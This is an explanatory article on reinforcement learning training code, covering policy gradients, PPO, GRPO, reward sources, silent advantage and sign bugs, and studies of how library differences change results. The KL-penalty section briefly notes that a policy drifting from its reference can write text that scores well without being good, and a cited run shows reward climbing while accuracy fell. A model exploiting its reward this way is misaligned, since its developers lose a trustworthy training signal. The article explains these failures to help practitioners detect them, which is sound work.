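# Reward and advantage bugs in reinforcement learning code

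## What reinforcement learning code computes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, separate code gives each outcome a number called the reward, and an update rule makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games or control robots and, in recent years, language models that follow instructions, write software and solve mathematics problems.

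Reinforcement learning code updates the model using the advantage, a number computed from the reward that measures how much better an action did than some baseline. The sign of the advantage determines whether the action becomes more or less probable, and its size helps determine by how much. Small mistakes in computing the advantage change what the model learns to do, often without any error message.

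### Policy, return, value and advantage

The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the model being trained. It gives each possible action $a$ a probability in the current state $s$, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. For a simulated robot, the state might be the positions and speeds of its joints, and the action a set of motor forces. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

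An action can pay off long after the policy takes it, so the code adds up rewards over time. The return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return. Language-model training almost always sets $\gamma = 1$. The reward there judges the whole response, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less credit than late ones.

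The value function $V(s)$ predicts the policy's average return from state $s$. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus that average. If an action leads to an expected return of 7 in a state where the average is 9, its advantage is −2, and training will make the action less likely even if every reward along the way was positive.

### One batch through the code

Training repeats the same cycle, often thousands of times:

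1. The current policy acts, and the code records each state, each action and the probability the policy gave that action. A robot policy runs for a fixed number of steps; a language model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The code assigns rewards. A game can pay out at every step, while a language model usually gets one reward, at the end of the response.
3. The code subtracts a baseline from what each action earned. The results are the advantages.
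4. The code combines the advantages with the policy's probabilities into a single number, the loss.
5. Automatic differentiation, the part of a deep-learning library that computes derivatives, works out how the loss changes with each parameter. An optimizer then moves the parameters a small step, and the next cycle samples from the new policy.

Steps 3 to 5 rest on one formula, the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give it as

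$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions in the batch and $p_t$ is the current policy's probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. For each action, the code computes the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable and multiplies it by the action's estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$. It then averages the results over the batch.

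When there is only one step, the goal is to raise the expected reward, $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a) R(a)$. Its gradient is $\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) R(a)$, and because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, this equals $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\, R(a)$. The last expression is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the code can estimate it from samples without differentiating the reward. Anything that returns a number can therefore serve as a reward, including a game score, another neural network or a script that compares two strings.

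Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward does not change this average. The extra term is $b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, since the probabilities add up to 1. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action. A good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy.

Optimizers in deep-learning libraries minimize by convention, and reinforcement learning wants to maximize. Programmers reconcile the two with a minus sign:

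```
loss = -(advantages * log_probs).mean()
```

Minimizing this loss maximizes the objective. Without the minus sign, the same line trains the policy to minimize its reward.

### A worked update

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and the episode then ends. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and chooses A with probability $P(A) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Initially $\theta = 0$, so each action has probability 0.5. The expected reward is then 0.5, which serves as the baseline. The batch contains each action once.

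| Action | Reward | Advantage | Gradient of log-probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The average product is 0.25. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.25 and the probability of A rises from 0.5 to about 0.562. Both samples raise $\theta$, because making B less likely makes A more likely. Without a baseline, the two products would be 0.5 and 0. Their average would still be 0.25, but a batch containing only B would leave the policy unchanged.

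With the sign wrong, $\theta$ moves to −0.25 and the probability of A falls to about 0.438. You can't detect the mistake from the value of the loss. Both log-probabilities are equal and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so the loss is exactly 0 with or without the minus sign. In ordinary supervised training, a falling loss means the model fits its data better. The loss here is designed to have the right gradient, and its value is a poor measure of how well the policy performs.

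### PPO and GRPO

Sampling is slow, so programmers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm Schulman and colleagues introduced, corrects for this with the ratio of an action's current probability to the one recorded at sampling, $\rho_t = p_t / p_t^{\text{old}}$, and limits how much the policy can gain by moving that ratio away from 1:

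$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range; $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Despite the letter $L$, this is an objective to maximize. To minimize a loss instead, the code negates both terms inside the minimum and takes their maximum.

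In the two-action example, the ratio after the first step is 0.562/0.5, or 1.12, for A and 0.88 for B. Both are inside the clipping range, so a second step on the same batch still raises the probability of A, to about 0.622. The ratios are then 1.24 and 0.76. Each has passed the limit in the direction its advantage favors, so the clipped terms are constants and the gradient is zero. A third step on this batch changes nothing. If an update instead makes an action with a positive advantage much less probable, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the minimum selects it. Its gradient is not zero, and later steps can raise the probability again.

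Clipping made a large difference in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The variant with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because of a low score on one task.

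PPO usually gets its advantages from a learned value function through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a weighted sum of one-step prediction errors. For a language model that value function is typically another network about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Response $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets the advantage

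$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\text{std}(R)$ is their standard deviation. If one response out of four is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a false step inside a correct solution gets as much encouragement as the steps that mattered. The objective keeps PPO's ratio and clip. For response $i$ it is

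$$J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\left(C_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term (the minimum in the formula for $L^{\text{CLIP}}$) for token $t$ with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage, and $\beta D_{i,t}$ is a penalty for drifting from an earlier model. The code averages $J_i$ over the $G$ responses and then over the prompts in the batch. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and made one update per batch. Their 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

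### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second neural network. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from those comparisons to score any response. During policy training, the reward model stays frozen and scores each new response. PPO in this form needs four networks: the policy, the value function, the reward model and a frozen reference copy of the policy. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on RLHF, estimates that their weights alone take about 56 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

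Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, gives a unit test and an exact-match check as examples. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the grader runs the model's program against test cases in a sandbox. The source of the reward and the method of estimating advantages are separate choices. For example, Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO with a learned reward model, but most people now use it with a checking program.

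The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the code estimates it by comparing the probabilities the two models give to each token. PPO conventionally subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. RLHF uses the penalty because a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and a policy that moves far from the reference model can produce text that scores well without being good.

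Many RLVR systems drop the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that distance from the training data is no longer a concern with a rule-based checker. *GRPO++*, Wolfe's survey of fixes to the algorithm, argues instead that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move away from its starting point. The first argument is the weaker of the two if the checker expects answers in a particular format, because its accuracy then depends on how the policy writes.

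### Errors, undocumented choices and biased formulas

When a training program doesn't compute what its users think it does, the cause is usually one of three things, and each needs a different kind of search.

A plain error is code that differs from what its author intended. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes one in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. In the GRPO code, one line of a correction to the KL term used an average over the whole sequence in place of each token's probability ratio. The loss fell and the evaluation metrics seemed to improve, but the gradients were wrong throughout every affected run. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the specification for DeepSeek-V3, the model whose method it was meant to follow. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar case from supervised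 fine-tuning. Training code often splits a batch into smaller pieces to save memory and adds up their gradients. In one configuration of the DeepSpeed library, a copying step was in the wrong branch of an if-statement, so only the first piece's gradients reached the optimizer.

An undocumented choice is a detail that the paper leaves out and the results depend on. The code does what its author meant, but a reader who rebuilds it from the paper gets something different. Several open projects at first failed to reproduce the results of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO popular. Wolfe infers that the R1 paper may have omitted some necessary details, though failed replications can have other causes. A smaller case is easy to verify. The GRPO formula contains the word "std", and a sample's standard deviation is commonly computed by dividing by either the number of responses, $G$,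 or $G-1$. Lambert writes the formula with $G$, but the code beside it calls a PyTorch function that uses $G-1$ by default. The two results differ by less than 1% with 64 responses and by about 41% with two.

When a published formula is biased, code that implements it exactly still pushes the policy toward something other than the stated goal. Liu and colleagues found two such biases in GRPO, one from dividing by the response length $|o_i|$ and one from dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing by length gives a long wrong answer a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so among wrong answers the policy comes to favor long ones. Comparing the code with the paper cannot reveal this kind of bias, which Liu and colleagues found by deriving the gradient again from the original goal.

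The boundaries depend on what the author intended, which can be hard to determine, as the division by length shows. The division is part of GRPO's published formula but not PPO's, yet all five open-source PPO codebases that Liu and colleagues examined performed it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Lambert describes the division as a common implementation practice that is not part of the formal derivation. Whether it is an error or an undocumented choice depends on whether the programmers knew they were departing from the formula, which can't be determined from the code.

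An advantage with the wrong sign, scale or position does not necessarily stop the program. A program crashes when it attempts an operation the computer cannot carry out, such as multiplying arrays of incompatible shapes. The wrong advantage is still a number in an array of the right shape, and automatic differentiation computes the exact gradient of whatever expression it is given. Lambert lists bugs that let training continue while the model learns the wrong thing: counting the prompt's tokens in the loss, attaching the reward to the last slot in the array when the response ended earlier, or reusing stored probabilities as if they were current. The last of these keeps the PPO ratio near 1, so the clip never activates.

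Learning curves may not help much either. A policy can still improve on a gradient that is only partly right, and the training reward comes from the same code that may contain the fault. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. According to *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), small inconsistencies in numerical precision or configuration often show up only after prolonged training, when the run has used much of its computing budget and the cause is hard to trace.

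There is no good count of how common silent faults are in reinforcement learning code. The nearest figure is for deep-learning software in general. *Plumbline* (2026) cites a study of four frameworks in which 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs produced incorrect results without a crash. The true share is probably higher, because the study could include only bugs that someone had found and fixed, and bugs that crash the program are much easier to find.

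## How much small code differences change results

Several research groups have measured how much code differences change training results, either by comparing versions of one algorithm with matched settings or by switching single details on and off within one program. Most of the differences were defensible programming choices rather than bugs, so the results show how sensitive training is to its code but give only a rough idea of how much harm a typical bug does. Nearly all the experiments used Atari games or simulated robots, where training runs take little enough computing time to repeat many times. Language-model training uses different code and rewards, so the percentages may not carry over.

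### One algorithm in several codebases

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations each of two algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, limits the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns to predict the return of each action and trains the policy to output the action with the highest prediction. The tasks used two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah.

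Each version trained for 2 million steps with five random seeds. A seed sets the random number generator's starting state, so changing it changes the initial weights and the sampled actions. The table gives the average final return and its standard error for a policy network with two layers of 64 units.

| Algorithm | Codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code | 2674 ± 227 | 1939 ± 140 |
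| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 2828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| TRPO | rllab | 1303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 1632 ± 459 | 4198 ± 606 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 593 ± 155 | 2771 ± 535 |
| DDPG | rllab | 749 ± 271 | 1573 ± 385 |

On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code scored more than nine times as high as the version in OpenAI's Baselines library. The gap is about six standard errors, so random seeds are unlikely to explain it. On Hopper the two scored roughly the same, so a programmer who tested only there would have concluded that they matched. The choice of codebase could also change which algorithm looked better. DDPG beat TRPO on HalfCheetah by a factor of 20 when both came from Baselines, but there was no clear winner between rllab's DDPG and the original TRPO.

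Henderson and colleagues matched the hyperparameters (the settings a user chooses before training) but did not isolate the causes. They knew of some remaining differences, such as the optimizer that trains the value function. We can't tell from the experiment whether any of the six programs contained an error.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" also measures how far results differ when only the seed changes. It takes ten runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah with identical code and settings, splits them into two sets of five and compares the average learning curves. A t-test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that the two sets came from different algorithms, but both came from the same one. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two sets of five, and some are bound to produce very different averages. A researcher with only five runs per algorithm can't tell whether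 chance has produced such a split.

### Details missing from the PPO paper

Comparing whole codebases doesn't show which difference in the code changed the results. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) instead examined a single program, OpenAI's standard PPO code. They listed nine features that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all, and called them code-level optimizations.

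| Feature | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Applies a PPO-style clip to changes in the value function's predictions |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum |
| Initialization | Starts from orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently in each layer |
| Learning-rate annealing | Shrinks the optimizer's steps as training goes on, for some tasks |
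| Reward clipping | Limits each reward to a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalization | Rescales the policy's inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Observation clipping | Limits those inputs to a range, usually −10 to 10 |
| Activation function | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5 |

Engstrom and colleagues had the resources to fully test only the first four. They trained policies with all 16 on-off combinations on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, searching for the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initialization and learning-rate annealing each had a significant effect, and all three were necessary for the highest scores.

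They then asked how much of PPO's improvement over TRPO came from such features. PPO-M is PPO without the nine features, and TRPO+ is TRPO with PPO's features added. Together with standard PPO and TRPO, these let the table compare both algorithms with and without the features. Each average return in the table comes from at least 80 trained policies.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO+ | PPO-M | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
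| Walker2d | 2791 | 3050 | 2735 | 3292 |
| Hopper | 2043 | 2466 | 2142 | 2513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1030 | 674 | 806 |

PPO beats TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Replacing TRPO with PPO-M, which is PPO without the added code features, changes only the algorithm and accounts for −56, 99 and 88 of those points. Adding the features accounts for the other 557, 371 and 132 points, or 111%, 79% and 60% of the gain.

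The features' share of the gain depends on whether they are added before or after the switch from TRPO to PPO. Adding them to TRPO first yields 259, 423 and 444 points, or 52%, 90% and 202% of the gain. The features account for more than half in either order, though only barely on Walker2d when they are added first. On Humanoid, TRPO+ outscores PPO by 224 points. That comparison somewhat favors TRPO+, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of features but used the standard combination for PPO.

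Clipping mattered less than the original PPO experiments suggested, where the variant without clipping or a penalty scored worse on average than random play. Engstrom and colleagues' later version without clipping scored 2867 on Walker2d, 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, and did clearly worse than standard PPO only on Walker2d. The two results are compatible. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each variant, and the policy learning rates they chose for the one without clipping were five to eight times lower. The smaller steps probably did much of what clipping does, which is to limit how far each update moves the policy.

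The features also changed how PPO behaved during training. In PPO-M, the KL divergence between successive policies tended to rise as training went on, while in standard PPO it peaked halfway through and then fell. Neither version kept the probability ratios inside the clipping range. Every ratio is 1 at the start of the first gradient step on each batch, so the clip has no effect on that step, and its size depends on the optimizer's settings.

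These results suggest why it is hard to find a bug by looking at scores. Removing all nine features reduced PPO's return on Walker2d by 557 points, or 17%. That loss is obvious with 80 policies per estimate, but with five, the 95% confidence interval would be about four times as wide, or roughly ±540 points around each average. A bug that lowered returns by that much could easily be mistaken for an unlucky set of seeds. Engstrom and colleagues had a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO, and they thank another researcher, Chloe Hsu, for finding it.

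Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of this kind in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They built more than 50 such choices into a single program and trained over 250,000 policies on five simulated control tasks. They couldn't run every combination, so they varied related choices together at random and looked at which values were common among the best runs. Observation normalization helped on nearly every task, as did starting with very small weights in the policy's last layer, which makes its first actions nearly independent of what it observes. Value clipping hurt performance, so users who copied it from the standard PPO code might have done better without it.

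Anyone rebuilding PPO had to find these features in code that kept changing. For *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), Huang, Dossa and colleagues went through the commit history of OpenAI's Baselines library. They used the version of January 31, 2020, the last one OpenAI had merged, as their reference. Later libraries, including Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, follow that version closely.

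Thirteen of the 37 details apply to every task. Nine are for Atari games, nine for robot control, five for policies with a recurrent memory, and one for tasks that need several separate choices at each step. Some are parts of the published algorithm, like GAE and the clipped objective. Others are easy to overlook. The code adds $10^{-5}$ to a denominator in the Adam optimizer, for example, instead of PyTorch's default of $10^{-8}$. In Atari games, it presses the fire button at the start and treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode.

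Two versions of the same library may give results that differ as much as those from separate libraries. In scores collected by the ICLR Blog Track post, an earlier version of Baselines' second PPO program averaged 114 points on the game Breakout, and the 2020 version averaged 409. On the robot task Hopper, the two were close, at 2316 and 2449. The scores come from separate benchmark runs, so different settings may explain some of the Breakout gap. Still, "the Baselines implementation of PPO" is too vague a description for a paper because it doesn't identify the version.

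### Five PPO libraries on 56 games

Researchers often treat different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) identified 23 papers that did so. Some used a library's version of an algorithm in place of the original, and some used two versions of one algorithm in the same study.

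A small pilot study trained five versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), an older algorithm that learns the value of each action, on three Atari games. Most did worse or less consistently than the version in Google's Dopamine library, which the algorithm's creators had vouched for. Differences in the code may partly explain the results. For example, a DQN takes random actions at first and gradually takes fewer. The Stable Baselines3 version began reducing them immediately, while Dopamine's waited until much later.

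The main experiment compared the PPO implementations in OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. Each library trained five policies on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. The whole study took about 10,000 GPU hours. The experiment used differential testing, which means giving several programs the same input and comparing their outputs. Here the input was a set of hyperparameters close to those in the original PPO paper, and the output was the trained policy's score.

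Differential testing is simple when a program always gives the same output for the same input. Reinforcement learning does not, so Hundal and colleagues compared distributions of scores. They first put all games on one scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{policy's mean reward} - \text{random play}}{\text{human play} - \text{random play}}$$

The mean covers the last 100 training episodes. A score of 0 equals random play and 1 equals a professional human tester, so anything above 1 counts as superhuman.

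They then used stratified bootstrap confidence intervals to estimate how much a result depends on the particular runs. For one library, the procedure goes like this:

1. For each game, draw five scores at random from the five that the library achieved. The same score can come up more than once.
2. Pool the draws from all 56 games and compute the statistic of interest, such as the share of superhuman runs.
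3. Repeat both steps many times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

"Stratified" refers to the first step, which always takes five scores from each game. Although five runs give only a rough estimate for a single game, all 280 runs together give a fairly precise one for the whole set.

To compare library X with library Y, Hundal and colleagues estimated the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of X beats a run of Y on a randomly chosen game:

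$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{W_m + \tfrac{1}{2}T_m}{N^2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of games and $N$ is the number of runs per game. The comparison pairs every run of X with every run of Y on the same game, so five runs of each give 25 pairs per game. $W_m$ is the number of pairs in game $m$ in which X's run scored higher, and $T_m$ is the number of ties. Hundal and colleagues called X better if the estimate was above 0.5, the interval excluded 0.5, and the interval's upper end was above 0.75.

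Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines were superhuman in 50% of their runs, compared with less than 15% for RLlib and Tianshou. Each of the first three libraries was also better than both RLlib and Tianshou by the probability-of-improvement test. The test showed no overall difference among those three, but their average rewards differed significantly in nine individual games.

Some of the nine differences are probably due to chance, because Hundal and colleagues tested each of the 56 games at the 5% level. At that level, about three games would show a difference even if the programs were identical. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, leaves four games: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull. The differences in these four are too large to be due to chance. According to Hundal and colleagues, researchers who used any of the popular small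 subsets of the benchmark, such as five-game sets, would have missed the differences in six of the nine games.

### What caused the differences

Hundal and colleagues looked for causes by reading the code of the three stronger libraries, making one detail consistent at a time and retraining. They found three inconsistencies. Two of these were that the libraries clipped gradients with different functions and that only Baselines averaged gradients across parallel processes. Turning off either clipping or averaging did not remove the differences in results.

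The third inconsistency was the maximum episode length. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL ended each game after 108,000 frames, about half an hour of play. Baselines relied on an older package of game environments with a higher default limit. Each library used the default of the package it depended on, so the difference arose without a coding error. The table shows average rewards before and after Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit.

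| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

The longer episode limit removed the significant differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. Hundal and colleagues attribute this to training, because policies spent longer in each game before it restarted. Some of the effect may come from scoring. The reward is a total over the episode, so a policy that survives to the limit in Atlantis collects more under a longer limit even if it plays no better. In Tennis, a losing policy has more time to fall behind. The experiment changed the limit for training and scoring together, so it can't separate the two effects.

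Six games still differed, although only the difference in Chopper Command would pass the stricter threshold. When Hundal and colleagues reported the problem, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies, in the handling of time limits and in value clipping. Either could explain the remaining differences, but the study does not test them.

The RLlib and Tianshou results need a different explanation. Their policies may have played better than the records suggest. Atari training code usually clips each reward to between −1 and 1 so that games with large point values don't produce very large updates. If the program records rewards after clipping, the log won't show the game's score. A policy that earns 1,000 points in steps of 10 would appear to have earned 100. Dividing that number by a human's unclipped score would make a good policy look poor.

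In at least one comparison of two libraries, a large gap in reward seems to come from how the rewards were recorded. In *PPO results do not match StableBaselines3 results with same settings*, a post on the RLlib user forum, a programmer reports an average reward below 100 on the game Alien with RLlib and above 1,000 with Stable Baselines3. The RLlib script clips rewards inside the game environment, before RLlib receives them, so the average it records is of clipped rewards. The Stable Baselines3 figure appears to be the game's own score. Clipping alone might therefore produce a gap of about ten to one, and the post gives no good evidence that RLlib learned less.

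Some evidence suggests that Tianshou's low results come from recording clipped rewards. Tianshou did well on Pong and Tennis, where each point is worth 1 and clipping changes nothing, and badly on most other games, as clipped records would predict. But Hundal and colleagues point out that Pong and Tennis are also easy, so a policy that had learned poorly might show the same pattern. Tianshou's developers traced the low results to a misleading code example in their repository, though Hundal and colleagues do not describe the example further. Either way, the results reflect an example script more than the library's PPO algorithm.

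RLlib's low scores are harder to dismiss. A second forum post, *Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, describes a setup much like Hundal and colleagues' and reports scores on Pong of about −20 with RLlib and about 20 with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a reward of −20 means losing almost every point, which clipping can't explain. The RLlib policy had learned essentially nothing, because of either a bug in the library or a mistake in the configuration. Hundal and colleagues found no cause, got no reply from RLlib's developers about PPO, and acknowledge that their own configuration might be at fault.

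### When the choice of library changes a conclusion

Code differences can change scores without changing a study's conclusions. If a library lowers every score equally, for example, the ranking stays the same. To test whether conclusions change, Hundal and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, which recommended settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah and has more than 300 citations. They kept the same settings but used Stable Baselines3's version of DDPG.

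Two of the 2017 study's three conclusions changed in the repeat. The study found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units was the best of three, but in the repeat that network only tied with one that had two 100-unit layers. The study also found that leaving rewards unscaled was best, but in the repeat no reward scale was better than another. The third conclusion, that a batch size of 128 is better than 64 or 32, stayed the same.

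Hundal and colleagues say that the outcomes "flipped", which is a little strong, because in both cases a clear winner became a tie and no ranking reversed. Chance may explain part of the change, since each setting had only five runs, and Henderson and colleagues' experiment with seeds shows how unreliable five runs can be on this same task. Either way, someone choosing settings may get no benefit from the recommended values in a different library.

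*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis from Leiden University, is the most direct test of rankings. It compared PPO, TD3 and SAC in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. The libraries largely matched the results in the original papers, but the same algorithm with the same hyperparameters sometimes performed significantly differently from one library to another. Janssens attributes some of the code differences to incorrect methods or altered formulas, and many others to deliberate attempts to make training more stable.

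The three algorithms ranked mostly the same in every library when hyperparameters were matched, but not when each library used its default settings. Janssens ran each experiment five times and acknowledges that this is low, so small changes in rank deserve little weight. The result for default settings matters more in practice because many researchers run baseline algorithms with the library's defaults.

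## Setting the sign, scale and limits of the reward

Training code often changes the reward before computing an advantage. It may multiply the reward by a constant, shift it or clip extreme values. Some of these changes don't affect which policy is best, but others give the agent a different task.

### Changes that preserve the best policy

Suppose the code replaces every reward $r_t$ with $c\,r_t + b$. Without discounting, an episode of $T$ steps whose return was $G$ now has the return

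$$G' = cG + bT$$

Multiplying every return by a positive $c$ doesn't change which policy has the highest average return. If all episodes have the same length, $bT$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change the ranking either. With discounting, $T$ becomes $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the same for every policy.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy if the policy can influence when the episode ends, because each extra step adds the constant again. In a maze where each step gives a reward of -1 and the episode ends at the exit, the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step give +1, so the best policy never leaves. A language model that gets one undiscounted reward per response doesn't have this problem, because the constant is added only once, however long the response is. A constant added at every token would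 favor long responses if positive and short ones if negative.

| Change to the reward | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | None |
| Add a constant per step, equal episode lengths | None |
| Add a constant per step, varying lengths | Favors longer or shorter episodes |
| Flip the sign | The worst policy becomes the best |
| Clip to a range | Can change if any reward lies outside the range |

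Programmers also add rewards of their own to guide a policy through tasks where the real reward is rare, a practice known as reward shaping. One form of it is safe. The programmer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over an episode the terms cancel in pairs, and the discounted sum of the additions is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

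The policy doesn't control the starting state $s_0$, so only the final state's potential can distort the goal, and the code has to set that potential to zero. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) found that developers sometimes forget to do this. The study classified faults from 2,787 GitHub items and Stack Exchange posts, mostly by people using existing reinforcement learning libraries.

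Other shaping rewards can compete with the real reward. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tested a shaped reward of 5 for winning and 7 for each combat unit built in a small strategy game. In an example of typical play, the resulting policy built units and attacked but still hadn't won by step 6,000. A policy that learned from the match result, with a shaped policy helping it explore, was about to win at step 440.

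### Sign errors

A sign can flip wherever one piece of code counts in costs and the next counts in rewards:

- The environment returns a cost, such as the distance to a target, and the training code reads it as a reward.
- A function returns a penalty as a negative number and the calling code subtracts it again. A reward of 10 with a penalty of 2 becomes $10 - (-2) = 12$.
- The code passes an objective that it should maximize to an optimizer that minimizes.

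In the earlier two-action example, action A earned 1 and action B earned 0. If the code treats the reward as a cost and negates it, A earns −1 and the baseline is −0.5.

| Action | Reward | Advantage | Gradient of log-probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The first update lowers the probability of A to 0.438, just as a wrong sign in the loss did. If later batches contain the two actions in proportion to their probabilities, A's probability is about 0.13 after ten updates, instead of the 0.87 it would reach with the correct sign.

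If the sign is flipped in the loss, the logged average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.13, so the learning curve reveals the error. If the sign is flipped in the reward itself, the logged average rises from −0.5 to −0.13, as it would in a successful run. Only a separate measure of success, such as the number of games won, would then expose the error.

Two sign errors can also cancel, and fixing only one then breaks a working program. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a code change that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent text, but it learned to produce what people had rated worst.

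### Reward clipping

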